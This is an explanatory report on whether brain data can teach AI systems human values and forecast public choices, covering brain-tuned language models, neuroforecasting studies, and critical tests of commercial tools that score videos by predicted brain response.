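The EEG experiments inferred what people thought of particular sentences and images. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) instead used brain data to fine-tune language models. They trained existing models further to predict brain scans of people judging right and wrong. Donoso hopes that brain data can teach AI systems what people value, and this experiment comes closest to trying that with moral values. The models became neither more brain-like nor consistently better at judging moral text.

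### Scans of people judging harm

The scans came from *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions* (Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues, 2013), which studied how the brain distinguishes deliberate harm from accidents. In its first experiment, 23 adults read 60 short stories in an fMRI scanner. Each story appeared in four steps over 18 seconds: background, action, outcome and intention. In a story about a cousin with a peanut allergy, for example, the reader learned either that "you had no idea" about the allergy or that "you definitely knew". Participants then rated how much blame "you" deserved, from 1 to 4. Twelve stories described deliberate harm, 12 accidental harm and 12 neutral acts such as eating lunch. The other 24 described disgusting but harmless acts.

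The researchers focused on regions that are active when people think about other people's thoughts, including the right temporo-parietal junction (RTPJ), above and behind the right ear. They compared each region's pattern of activity across voxels in one half of the scans with its pattern in the other half. In the RTPJ, patterns for the same kind of harm (deliberate or accidental) correlated at about 0.83, and patterns for different kinds at about 0.80. The difference is small, but it recurred in two further experiments with other people and stories, and none of the other three regions showed it. People whose RTPJ patterns differed more between the two kinds of harm also distinguished more sharply between them in their ratings (*r* = 0.6).

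Koster-Hale and colleagues describe this activity as one input to moral judgment. Blame also depends on factors such as how severe the harm was and whether someone forced the person to act.

### The moral text and the training

Karpov and colleagues measured moral judgment with part of ETHICS, a benchmark of over 130,000 examples that tests language models on morality. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark. In the commonsense part, a model predicts whether the narrator of a first-person account clearly should not have acted that way. Crowd workers wrote the short accounts. The long ones came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. A high score therefore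 shows that a model can identify uncontroversial wrongs, as judged by English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Annotators in India agreed with the labels 93.9% of the time.

Karpov and colleagues fine-tuned four models from 2018–2021, all tiny by current standards. These models convert a passage into a list of numbers rather than writing text as a chatbot does, and a small added layer, called a head, computes an answer from those numbers. One head predicted the ETHICS label, and another predicted the scan of a person reading a moral story. An existing brain atlas had reduced the scan to 1,024 numbers, each summarizing activity in one part of the brain. The researchers trained models on ETHICS alone, on the scans alone, or on both, either together or in sequence.

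The researchers graded the language model with a BrainScore, which measures how well the model's internal activity predicts the scans. For each of the model's layers, they calculated the correlation between predicted and held-out recordings, the same measure used to test encoding models, and then combined the results.

### What the scans changed

The table shows average accuracy on the ordinary ETHICS test, where guessing gives 50%, and the BrainScore before and after training on both kinds of data.

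| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, ETHICS only | Accuracy, ETHICS and scans | BrainScore before | BrainScore after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 108 million | 58.3% (7 runs) | 57.0% (35 runs) | Not reported | Not reported |
| BERT-large | 333 million | 59.2% (16 runs) | 62.0% (28 runs) | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 79.0% (18 runs) | 80.6% (4 runs) | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 864 million | 64.1% (3 runs) | 52.9% (9 runs) | 0.271 | 0.273 |

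Accuracy rose slightly for two models and fell for the other two, but these differences are hard to interpret because training was unreliable. With ETHICS alone, RoBERTa's runs ranged from about 50% to 92%, so some had learned nothing. BERT-base averaged 58%, although Hendrycks and colleagues had reached 86.5% with it. The scans could have improved accuracy by a few points without anyone being able to tell. The best single run, trained on ETHICS alone, reached 92.3%.

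Karpov and colleagues wanted to know whether a more brain-like model would make better moral judgments. None of their training methods raised the BrainScore significantly, so the experiment leaves that question open.

Even a high BrainScore would not show that a model processes moral stories as people do. For example, Toneva (2026) reports in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* that language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, because words with more letters usually have more sounds. When her team disrupted a model's information about word length, the model could no longer make this prediction. Models could use a similar shortcut with the moral stories, because the amount of text on the screen grew with each step. Karpov and colleagues included visual regions as a control, and the models scored no better in the regions linked to morality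 and to thinking about other minds.

### Why the scans may have taught the models little

Each person spent only 33 minutes on the stories and read each one once. Koster-Hale and colleagues detected the difference between deliberate and accidental harm by averaging responses over several stories, but a model fine-tuned on the scans has to learn from noisy responses to single stories.

The atlas probably removed much of the difference as well. Koster-Hale and colleagues found the difference in the fine pattern of activity within a region of at most 3 cubic centimetres. An atlas that divides the whole brain into 1,024 parts represents a region that small with perhaps two or three numbers. The RTPJ was also slightly more active overall for accidental harm, and the atlas could have preserved that information. But the head had to predict activity across the whole brain, so predicting responses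 to reading could reduce its error far more than predicting responses to intent.

The stories about disgusting acts may not have helped either, because Chakroff, Dungan and colleagues (2016) found in *When minds matter for moral judgment* that the brain encodes intent for harmful acts but not for impure ones. Karpov and colleagues concluded that progress would require more data on moral reasoning.

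### Brain-tuning with longer recordings

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) had more success with longer recordings in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*. Brain-tuning means fine-tuning a model on brain recordings from a natural task, such as listening to a story. They fine-tuned speech models, which take sound as input, on scans of eight people who each heard 6.4 hours of stories, about 12 times as much per person as in the moral data. They also trained only on voxels with a reliable signal, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person.

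In two of the three model families, brain-tuning improved the prediction of new scans in language regions by about 30%. All three families also got better at tasks such as identifying words and types of sentence. The exception was recognizing emotion in a voice, which improved slightly in one family and declined slightly in the other two. When the researchers shuffled blocks of scans so that they no longer matched the stories, the models got worse, so the improvements depended on what the scans contained.

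What the models learn from brain scans also seems to carry over to other people and instruments. Toneva reports that brain-tuned models predict brain activity better for new listeners and new stories. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) extends this to recordings from electrodes placed directly on the brain.

A further control by Moussa and colleagues makes the result less encouraging for moral data. They tuned speech models to imitate the internal activity of text models, without brain data, and this improved performance on the same two tasks that had gained most from brain-tuning. The speech models lacked information about meaning, which either brain data or text models could supply. Karpov's models were already text models and had learned from many descriptions of accidents and bad intentions, so scans of moral judgment would have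 to add something that this text lacks.

No one appears to have repeated Karpov's experiment with newer models and brain scans of moral judgment. The closest later work is *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026), which used scans of people reading a *Harry Potter* chapter or stories from a radio show. Merlin and Toneva tuned BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model either towards the scans or away from them, then tested the tuned models on more than 200 language data sets. Models tuned away from the scans generally did worse than controls trained the same way on shuffled scans.

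Models tuned to predict the scans did better than these controls in every setting. However, the controls' training had pushed them away from predicting the shuffled scans, and this may have damaged the models. The original models are a fairer comparison, and they did better than the brain-tuned models in some settings. The tests covered grammar, meaning and reasoning, but not morality.

*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) found that using prompts and fine-tuning to make models expert in particular cognitive domains brought them closer to the matching brain systems. If the same held for morality, moral text could make a model more brain-like without training on brain scans. In Karpov's experiment, though, RoBERTa's BrainScore fell from 0.173 to 0.145 after training on ETHICS.

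### Learning values from similarity judgments

A developer can also compare a model's internal organization with people's by asking people which things are alike, which doesn't require a brain scanner. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, had people rate the morality of 50 actions from 0 to 100 and separately judge how similar the actions were to one another. They then gave a simple learning agent a fixed table of similarities taken from a language model. The agent tried 25 of the actions, received people's ratings as rewards, and used the table to estimate the ratings of other actions.

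Suppose the agent has learned that "steal candy" scores 10 and "buy a gift" scores 80, and must now estimate the score of "steal a gift". Simplified, its estimate is an average weighted by similarity. If the table gives stealing candy a weight of 0.8 and buying a gift 0.2, the estimate is 24. If the table instead reflects the shared word "gift" and gives stealing candy 0.2 and buying a gift 0.8, the estimate is 66, and the agent may steal the gift.

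Wynn and colleagues compared about 20 language models in this way. The more closely a model's table matched people's similarity judgments, the better the agent chose among the 25 actions it had not tried. The closeness of the match had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the average morality rating of the agent's choices and −0.69 with the number of bad choices (actions rated below 50). The evidence for safer learning is mixed, because while the agent was still learning about morality, a closer match correlated with higher average ratings (0.36) but also, weakly, with more bad choices (0.14).

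The effect of a very poor table was much clearer. An agent using people's own similarity judgments made about 38 bad choices in 1,000 steps, compared with 594 when the table reflected only the length of each description. Wynn and colleagues also gradually shifted the language models' tables towards people's judgments, and the agents improved, but the language models themselves were not retrained.

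For moral data, brain scans would have to beat a cheap baseline, people's online judgments of how similar actions are. Fifty actions form 1,225 pairs, and people's ratings of those pairs make a table of similarities. Researchers could build the same kind of table from scans by correlating the brain patterns for each pair of actions. They could then give each table to a different agent and test which agent makes better choices among new actions.

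### Representing a moral distinction and acting on it

Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient for learning values. In their experiment, the values came from the ratings, so if someone reversed every rating, turning 90 into 10, the same table would help the agent find the most harmful actions.

Brain-like activity has the same limitation. A fraudster who wants to pass off deliberate harm as an accident needs to understand the difference. A model that reproduced the RTPJ's patterns perfectly would also represent that difference, but the rest of its training would determine whether it avoided causing harm. ETHICS can't reveal this because it tests moral knowledge rather than conduct. Researchers would have to observe how models act, for instance by giving a brain-tuned agent and an ordinary one a sales task in which deceiving customers is profitable.

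The scans also come from people whose judgments may be biased. In *Neuroanatomical correlates of forgiving unintentional harms*, participants condemned people more severely for actions that turned out badly, even when those people had meant no harm. Koster-Hale and colleagues also found that some participants readily forgave accidents while others gave more weight to the outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether bad luck can make a person more blameworthy. A model trained to predict these brain responses could learn either tendency, and the scans do not show which one people would endorse.

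Koster-Hale and colleagues also scanned 16 autistic adults reading the same stories. These adults' RTPJ patterns showed no detectable difference between deliberate and accidental harm. They still rated deliberate harm as far more blameworthy, although they forgave accidents somewhat less than the other participants did. People can evidently draw this moral distinction without the typical pattern, so a model may not need the pattern either. Developers who rewarded models for matching it would be treating the autistic participants' brain responses as errors, even where their moral judgments agreed with everyone else's.

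## Forecasting what the public chooses from measured brain activity

So far, brain data have added little to what a developer could learn from texts, images and people's ratings. The best evidence that they can add something comes from neuroforecasting, in which researchers record brain activity in a few dozen people and use it to predict how well a song, an advertisement or an appeal for money will do with the public. Typically they average one region's activity across the participants for each item, then test whether items with higher averages sell better or attract more funding. In some experiments, brain activity predicted the public's behaviour even though the same participants' ratings did not.

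### Songs and film projects

Berns and Moore (2011), in *A neural predictor of cultural popularity*, reused brain scans from an earlier experiment on how popularity ratings influence teenagers. The 27 adolescents they analysed had listened to 15-second clips by little-known artists and rated each song from one to five stars. About three years later, Berns and Moore found sales figures for 87 of the 120 songs. They identified regions where activity rose with average liking, including the nucleus accumbens, before comparing activity there with sales, so the sales figures couldn't influence the choice of regions. Accumbens activity correlated at 0.32 with the logarithm of sales, or 0.27 without one outlier. The liking ratings correlated with it at 0.11, which was not significant.

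A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variance in sales. The result also doesn't establish that the ratings were worse predictors, because with 87 songs the 95% confidence interval for their correlation with sales runs from about −0.10 to 0.31. When Berns and Moore defined a hit as 15,000 sales, their model correctly classified 80% of the other songs but only 30% of the hits. Labeling a random fifth of the songs as hits would, on average, have correctly classified 80% of the other songs and 20% of the hits. Fox News reported in *Teen brains can predict pop songs study finds* that the only three songs to sell more than 500,000 copies were outside the top ten for reward activity.

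Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, had 30 people decide in a scanner whether to fund 36 documentary films seeking money on Kickstarter. Each participant had $5, and one randomly chosen decision was carried out. Weeks later, 18 of the films had reached their funding targets. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 32 people and another 36 films, of which 14 succeeded. The table shows how often their models were right.

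| What the model predicted | From ratings and choices | From brain regions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a participant funded a film | 86.4% (ratings only) | 57.8% |
| Whether the public funded it | 52.9% | 59.1% |
| Whether the public funded it, second experiment | 55.8% | 61.1% |

Ratings predicted a participant's own choices far better than brain activity did, partly because people gave the ratings after choosing. Adding brain activity to the ratings did not improve the predictions. Brain activity outperformed ratings only in predicting the public's choices, so these results are of little use to a developer who can ask an individual user what she prefers.

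Even the advantage for public choices is less secure than it looks. In the second experiment, 22 of the 36 films failed, so always predicting failure would also have been right 61.1% of the time. Genevsky and colleagues describe balancing the two outcomes for individual choices but not for public ones. Their regression across films is a better test, and accumbens activity was the only significant predictor in both experiments (p = 0.029 in the first). But they chose which moments to measure partly by checking when activity differed between successful and failed films, which makes a positive result more likely.

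Success also varied with the type of picture in the appeal. In the first experiment, 10 of the 12 films advertised with a face succeeded, compared with 6 of 12 with text and 2 of 12 with a place. Predicting success for faces and failure for places, and guessing at random for text, would have been right 72% of the time. The researchers' best brain model, which used the whole brain, was right 67% of the time. However, the picture rule was chosen with the outcomes already known, and the accumbens result held when the researchers controlled for picture type.

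### News articles and the gain over ratings

Scholz, Baek and colleagues (2017), in *A neural model of valuation and information virality*, provide clearer evidence that adding brain activity to ratings can improve predictions. They scanned 41 people, and then 39 others, as they read the headlines and summaries of 80 *New York Times* health articles. Participants also rated how likely they were to share the articles on Facebook. The newspaper's readers shared the articles 117,611 times within 30 days of publication. The table shows how much of the variation in sharing each model explained.

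| Predictors | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' sharing intentions | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Brain activity | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Both | 19.2% | 19.1% |

Brain activity alone did better than the ratings in the first group and worse in the second, but adding it to the ratings improved the models' fit in both groups, by 7.9 and 5.3 percentage points. Scholz and colleagues registered their hypotheses before analysing the second group, which left them less freedom to pick a favourable model. But both groups read the same articles, so the second result shows that the finding extends to other people, but not whether it extends to other articles. The percentages also measure how well the models fit the data they were built on, and adding predictors never worsens that fit.

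A later analysis of responses to health news, *Health news sharing is reflected in distributed reward-related brain activity* (Doré, Scholz and colleagues, 2020), found that a reward-related pattern of activity across the whole brain provided information about sharing that self-reports and activity in the usual valuation regions did not.

Sharing an article is different from valuing what it says. Scholz and colleagues interpret activity in valuation regions as reflecting the expected value of sharing, which includes looking good and pleasing friends. They found that activity in regions linked to thinking about oneself and other people was related to public sharing only through the valuation regions. A writing assistant trained to raise the valuation signal might therefore learn to write articles that people want to be seen sharing.

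### Agreement between viewers

Some forecasts depend on how similarly people's brains respond over time, not on how strongly a region responds. Inter-subject correlation measures this similarity. In its simplest form, it is the average correlation between the recordings of every pair of viewers:

ISC = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ corr(*x*_i, *x*_j)

where *n* is the number of viewers, *x*_i is viewer *i*'s recording and the sum runs over all pairs. Twelve viewers make 66 pairs. If a scene holds everyone's attention, their recordings tend to rise and fall together, and if their minds wander, the recordings diverge.

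Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014), in *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, recorded EEG from 16 people watching the first episode of *The Walking Dead*. They combined the electrode signals to make the viewers' brain responses as similar as possible. Predictions from a model based on this similarity correlated at 0.40 with how often the original audience had tweeted about each scene, and at 0.60 with the size of the audience from minute to minute. Neither outcome measures liking; for example, people also tweet about scenes they hate.

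The researchers then showed 20 Super Bowl advertisements to 12 people. Agreement between their EEG recordings correlated at 0.81 with the ratings of an online panel of over 7,000 people. The 12 viewers' own average ratings correlated with the panel's at 0.77, so asking them to score each advertisement from 1 to 10 would have given almost the same forecast. With only 20 advertisements, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. When 14 other people watched the advertisements in an fMRI scanner, agreement between their scans did not significantly predict the panel's ratings (*r* = 0.34).

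EEG agreement correlated more strongly with the panel's ratings than with those of the people whose EEG was recorded, where the correlation was 0.51. Dmochowski and colleagues suggest that personal tastes affected the small group's ratings but averaged out in the large panel. Inter-subject correlation suits this purpose because it discards whatever is particular to one viewer. Like the late positive potential that Concept2Brain predicts, it can also be high for unpleasant material. Earlier fMRI studies found higher agreement during arousing and unpleasant scenes.

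*A Sound Prediction* found that the similarity between listeners' EEG recordings predicted how often people streamed popular songs, both three weeks and ten months after release. Combining this measure with the listeners' own ratings gave better predictions than the ratings alone.

### The nucleus accumbens account

It seems strange that activity in people's brains could forecast a market better than the choices those brains produce. The leading explanation is that a choice combines an early emotional response, which people largely share, with later considerations that are more personal. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, write the value *U* of option *o* to person *i* as

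*U*_io = *V*_ao + *V*_io

where *V*_ao is the shared part and *V*_io the personal part. They associate the shared part with the nucleus accumbens, which responds within seconds. The medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the vmPFC, then brings in memories, circumstances and plans. In the 2017 crowdfunding experiments, both regions predicted what participants chose, but only the accumbens predicted what the public chose.

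The researchers took scans from two earlier experiments, one on crowdfunding for films and one on online videos, and asked new groups of 2,956 and 992 people online to choose among the same items. They used only the brain activity from the first four seconds of each item, allowing for the delay in blood flow. Brain activity explained 25% of the variation in the online groups' choices for films and 22% for videos. The scanned participants' own choices explained 10% for films and less than 1% for videos.

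The researchers then divided each online group into quarters by how closely people resembled the scanned participants in traits such as age, education and income. For the crowdfunding films, the weight of the participants' choices fell from 0.44 in the most similar quarter to 0.28 in the least similar, while the weight of accumbens activity stayed at about 0.6. In the most similar quarter, the choices explained nearly as much as the brain data (19% against 21%), and the two together explained 36%. A representative sample would therefore have removed most of the brain data's advantage in this experiment, although the brain data still improved the prediction. But for the videos, the participants' choices predicted almost nothing even in the most similar quarter, so demographic differences can't fully explain that advantage.

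Random differences in taste can't explain it either, because averaging removes them from choices too. Suppose the personal part of value has nine times the variance of the shared part. The average value across 30 randomly chosen people would still correlate with the shared part at √(1/(1 + 9/30)), or 0.88. If average choices fail to forecast a market, then probably either the participants' tastes differ consistently from the public's, or participants are answering a different question from the one people face in the market. The second problem may be serious, since the online groups' preferences correlated at only 0.12 and 0.24 with the items' original success on Kickstarter and YouTube.

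Comparisons between participants' brain responses support the account more directly. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between participants was 0.44 for the films and 0.41 for the videos in the accumbens, compared with 0.27 and 0.20 in the medial prefrontal cortex.

But the accumbens is not always the best predictor. In *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior* (2012), medial prefrontal activity predicted which campaigns would bring more calls to a quit-smoking line, and self-reports did not. Genevsky and colleagues allow that different markets may draw on different regions, such as the anterior insula for insurance, which people buy to avoid a loss. That is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute unless researchers name the region before they know the outcome.

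People may also be able to report some of the early response if researchers ask the right question. *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment with 28 people on appeals for small loans. Average accumbens activity and participants' ratings of how positively excited they felt both forecast the appeals' success better than participants' choices did. Similar ratings did not forecast success in the crowdfunding experiments.

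### When the best forecast is furthest from reflection

If the account is right, accumbens activity forecasts markets well because it occurs before people have thought much about the choice. Suppose a woman is drawn to a film project but decides not to contribute because her rent is due. Someone forecasting the film's success can treat her reason as noise, since other people have other reasons. But an AI system meant to serve her should weigh that reason heavily. Training the system on her first response would reward it for making things attractive at first sight, whether or not she would enjoy them or approve of them on reflection.

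An early response is not always a worse guide, though, because deliberation may sometimes lose useful information. In *Brain activity of professional investors signals future stock performance*, investors could not predict which investments would do well, but their accumbens activity was higher for those that later outperformed the market. A brain signal also forecast calls to the quit-smoking line, a behaviour many people would endorse, although that signal came from the prefrontal cortex.

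Sales, shares and donations don't show whether people endorse their choices, because the totals include choices they regret. To find out, researchers would have to ask the film funders later whether they were glad they had contributed.

### Few items and missing failures

The main statistical limit in these experiments is the number of items, not the number of people. Genevsky and colleagues estimate that 20–25 participants are enough for a stable forecast in markets like theirs. But scanning more people would not make 36 films more representative of films in general. With 20 items, a correlation must exceed 0.44 to be statistically significant, and with 14 it must exceed 0.53. If the true correlation is 0.3, an experiment that small can reach significance only by overestimating it.

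In *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, Yun, Heaton and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 28 people watching 14 pitches from the television show *Shark Tank*. The balance of activity between the left and right frontal lobes in the first ten seconds predicted how much 497 other people wanted to invest, and agreement between viewers predicted which pitches won a deal. But according to the researchers' simulations, the experiment had only a 17% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between viewer agreement and an outcome, and a 38% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. They also searched for the moments when the signals were most informative, which made chance findings more likely, and they describe the work as exploratory.

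The largest body of evidence comes from *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, November 2025), which pooled raw data from 16 fMRI datasets, with 572 participants and 739 messages. The messages included health campaigns, film trailers and crowdfunding appeals (Penn Today, *Brain activity reveals what makes persuasive messages stick*). Activity linked to reward and to social thinking was associated with a message's effect on both the people scanned and the wider public. This activity also helped explain some of the effect on the public that participants' own reports did not.

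With 739 messages, the result is much less likely to depend on a few unusual items. But pooling can't correct for experiments that researchers never published or shared. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* lists Falk, Genevsky and Knutson, who published several of the original positive results, as coauthors of the pooled analysis. If laboratories that found nothing are missing from the pool, the combined estimate is too high. In a stronger test, many laboratories would fix the region, time window and model in advance, forecast new items, and compare the results with forecasts from ratings and from the content itself.

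## Scoring online videos by predicted brain response

The neuroforecasting experiments all measured people's brain responses with scanners or electrodes. Since Meta released TRIBE v2 in March 2026, developers have built tools that don't need these measurements. A marketer uploads a video, TRIBE v2 predicts the brain's response, and the tool converts the prediction into scores for qualities such as attention or emotion. These scores are evaluation signals, but a marketer who keeps re-editing a video until its score goes up is also using the score as a reward signal.

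According to The Keyword, Meta released the model to speed up neuroscience and enable new clinical uses, and has not presented it as an advertising tool. Adoption appears limited. Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a “Digital Twin” of the Brain* describes a few experimental tools but no integration into mainstream products such as Adobe Premiere or Meta's Ads Manager.

### How NeuroPeer computes a "Hook Score"

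NeuroPeer, a web service that scores videos from a link, has published its method:

1. TRIBE v2 predicts activity at 20,484 points on the cortex for each second of the video.
2. Software groups the points into about 1,000 small areas with a standard brain atlas, and then groups those areas into larger regions.
3. The software averages the predicted activity in each region and converts the averages into more than 18 marketing measures.

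The Hook Score would be the measure most familiar to marketers. It is based on predicted activity in the nucleus accumbens during a video's first three seconds. According to NeuroPeer's *Predict how brains respond to your content*, the score also accounts for avoidance signals from the anterior insula and predicts how often people stop scrolling to watch. NeuroPeer's makers say the mapping from brain regions to measures is their own interpretation, "not from the TRIBE v2 paper", and they do not guarantee marketing outcomes.

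The released TRIBE v2 does not predict activity in the nucleus accumbens, and the atlas in step 2 also covers only the cortex. The same problem affects NeuroPeer's measures based on the amygdala and the hippocampus. NeuroPeer's makers list another 8,802 subcortical voxels but don't name the extra weights needed to predict them. The weights from Fernandez could be used, but they are tuned to short clips and to the people in their training data.

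Every measure also depends on reverse inference, including those based on regions that the released model does cover.

| Measure | Region | In the released model? | What else could raise activity there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook Score | Nucleus accumbens | No | An unfamiliar image |
| Mind Wandering | Default mode network | Yes | A story that makes viewers think about their own lives |
| Message Clarity | Broca's and Wernicke's areas | Yes | Complicated sentences |
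| Aesthetic Quality | Medial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex | Yes | A tempting offer in an ugly advertisement |

A convoluted script could raise the Message Clarity score, because d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2 predicts a stronger response to complex sentences in Broca's area. NeuroPeer's makers count high activity as clarity only when "cognitive load" is low, but cognitive load is also a mental state they would have to infer.

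NeuroPeer's makers describe TRIBE v2 as an idealized focus group, free of wandering thoughts. If so, the Mind Wandering measure cannot show when a viewer's mind wanders. At most, it identifies scenes during which the default mode network was active in the people who supplied the training data.

To support the Hook Score, NeuroPeer cites experiments that measured accumbens activity in people. The score replaces that measurement with a prediction, which adds another possible source of error. In Berns and Moore's experiment, measured accumbens activity correlated at 0.32 with song sales, while Fernandez's predictions correlated at 0.165 with recordings from deep regions. If both figures applied to the accumbens and to online videos, and predicted activity were related to sales only through measured activity, predicted activity would correlate with sales at about 0.05. A researcher would need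 about 3,100 videos for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, TRIBE v2's developers caution that its predictions still need experimental testing.

Other tools work in similar ways. *Ad Brain Scorer* groups the cortical points into seven categories, compares each category with the global mean and converts the difference to a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is average. If the global mean is the mean for that advertisement, the scores show only how activity is distributed among regions, and a dull advertisement could get the same scores as a gripping one. NeuralPrint gives an example video 78 out of 100 for emotional impact and offers marketers predictions of purchase intent "at the brain level", but its documentation notes as a limitation that TRIBE v2 does not model decision-making.

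### A non-commercial licence

TRIBE v2's weights have a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, according to Meta's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. This Creative Commons licence lets people use and adapt the weights for non-commercial purposes if they credit Meta. Fernandez's subcortical weights have the same licence.

NeuroPeer's makers acknowledge that commercial use requires an agreement with Meta but do not say whether they have one. NeuralPrint's documentation restricts the model to academic and research projects, although its home page promotes it to marketers as a way to test advertisements before spending their budget. Using a tool may count as commercial even if the tool is free, because the licence defines non-commercial use by its purpose, and a company that scores its advertisements is seeking a commercial advantage.

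A company can avoid the restriction by training a model on its own recordings. Sostav.ru's *ИИ-модель предсказывает реакцию зрителей на рекламу на основе данных нейроисследований* (2026) reports that the Russian company Neiry Research presented a service on 25 November 2026 based on people's physiological responses to more than 3,000 advertisements. Neiry reports a correlation of 0.77 between the model's predictions of emotional engagement and the engagement of real respondents. This is evidence that the model predicts the company's own measurements, but not that those measurements predict sales.

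### Re-editing a video until the score rises

*VIRAL ENGINE*, a guide for people who make online videos, explains how to run TRIBE v2 without any special tool. The user averages the predicted activity over the whole cortex for each second and pastes the numbers for up to ten versions of a video into the chatbot Claude, which picks the best one. The user re-edits the weak moments, runs the model again, and repeats "until the brain stays engaged".

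The guide treats any second below the video's own average as a moment when viewers are losing interest. But unless a curve is flat, part of it lies below its average, so the method will find weak moments in even the best videos. The whole-cortex average also includes the default mode network, where the guide associates activity with mind wandering. More activity there raises the average and so counts as engagement.

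The guide is also inconsistent about timing. According to the guide, the model's output for second 10 is the response to second 5 of the video. The response to the first three seconds would then be in rows 6 to 8 of the table, but the suggested prompt asks Claude to judge the opening without mentioning a delay. But D'Ascoli and colleagues shifted the recordings by five seconds before training, so the guide's explanation may be wrong and the rows may need no correction.

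Suppose a creator follows the guide, posts the re-edited video and gets 200,000 views. She doesn't know how many views the original would have had. View counts vary widely between videos by the same person, and people are more likely to publicize a success than a failure. To find out whether re-editing helped, she would have to show the two versions to randomly chosen halves of the same audience, and do this for many videos.

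Even that would not show TRIBE v2 was useful. The guide's remedies include opening with the most striking image, cutting dull stretches and adding movement, which an editor might recommend for any video. A third version, edited using the same advice but without the model, would separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the advice.

### A test on 48 YouTube videos

In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (July 2026), Sahu and Pandey tested whether predicted brain activity shows which moments of a video people replay. They ran TRIBE v2, although they describe the model as the winner of the 2025 Algonauts contest, which was the first TRIBE. They name v2's released weights, and their predictions cover 20,484 cortical points, whereas the first version predicted 1,000 areas.

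The researchers took the first 60 seconds of 48 videos, including 17 music videos as well as talks, comedy and science. They reduced the predicted activity to one number per second, called global field power:

*e*(*t*) = √( (1/*V*) × Σ *P*(*t*, *v*)² )

*P*(*t*, *v*) is the predicted activity at point *v* in second *t*, and *V* is the number of points. Squaring makes large decreases count as much as large increases. If half the points are at +1 and half at −1, global field power is 1, while the plain average used in *VIRAL ENGINE* is 0.

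They compared this curve with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows the relative intensity of re-watching at 100 positions in a video. Both curves tend to change in a regular way over time. For instance, viewers often replay openings, and the predicted response often declines during a clip, so the two can correlate even if the model has no information about which moments are interesting. To control for position, the researchers fitted a parabola, *a* + *bt* + *ct*², to each curve, subtracted it, and correlated what remained. They then averaged the resulting partial correlations over the 48 videos.

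| Signal | Average partial correlation with replay |
|---|---|
| Whole cortex | 0.058 |
| Visual regions | −0.010 |
| Auditory regions | 0.065 |
| Salience regions (insula and cingulate) | 0.001 |
| Frontal regions | 0.023 |
| Parietal regions | 0.088 |
| vmPFC and nearby cortex, signed average | 0.088 |
| Anterior cingulate, signed average | 0.015 |
| Anterior insula, signed average | 0.037 |
| Loudness of the soundtrack | 0.040 |
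| Motion in the picture | −0.061 |

The 95% confidence interval for the whole cortex includes zero (−0.04 to 0.15), and the result was no better than loudness, which is easy to compute (*p* = 0.74 for the difference). In a pilot with only music videos, the raw correlations were 0.3 to 0.8, but they came from replayed openings and did not extend to other kinds of video. The signed averages distinguish increases from decreases, as the neuroforecasting experiments did, but the interval for the vmPFC also includes zero.

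The data favour no effect, though not overwhelmingly. Sahu and Pandey report a Bayes factor of 3.2, meaning the data are 3.2 times as likely if there is no effect as under an alternative that allows a range of effect sizes. Someone who initially considered the two hypotheses equally probable should now assign a probability of 0.76 to there being no effect. The researchers had also planned to test whether they could rule out correlations above 0.10, but their 90% interval excludes only those above 0.14.

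A correlation of 0.058 would have little practical use even if it were real. If a score had that correlation with the quality of different versions of a video, choosing the highest-scoring of ten versions would improve quality by 0.09 standard deviations on average.

Noise in the replay data could hide an effect. Sahu and Pandey compared the odd-numbered positions on each graph with the even-numbered ones and estimated a reliability of 0.82. At that reliability, a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9. But adjacent positions on a smooth curve have similar values even if a different group of viewers would have produced a different curve, so the true maximum could be lower.

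### How a trained model reached 0.47

Global field power might miss a pattern that a trained model could find. Sahu and Pandey therefore reduced the predicted activity to 100 components and fitted a ridge regression to the replay curves of 47 videos. They used it to predict the curve of the 48th, and repeated this, leaving out each video in turn. The correlation was 0.47, eight times the earlier result.

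Testing on whole videos that were not used to fit the regression is normally a good safeguard, but it failed here because replay curves have similar shapes. If most videos have a sharp peak just after the opening, for example, the position control cannot remove it, because a parabola bends only once. The regression can then score well by predicting the same peak for every video. This requires only information about how much time has passed, which the predicted activity may contain if it follows a typical course after any video starts.

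Three checks confirmed this explanation:

- The researchers ignored the brain predictions and used the average replay curve of the other videos, after the same position control, as the prediction for each one. This also reached 0.47.
- They compared the regression's prediction for one video with the replay curves of the others. The correlation was still 0.32.
- They replaced the parabola with a more flexible curve. The regression's correlation with a video's own replay curve fell to 0.14, and its correlation with other videos' curves was 0.15.

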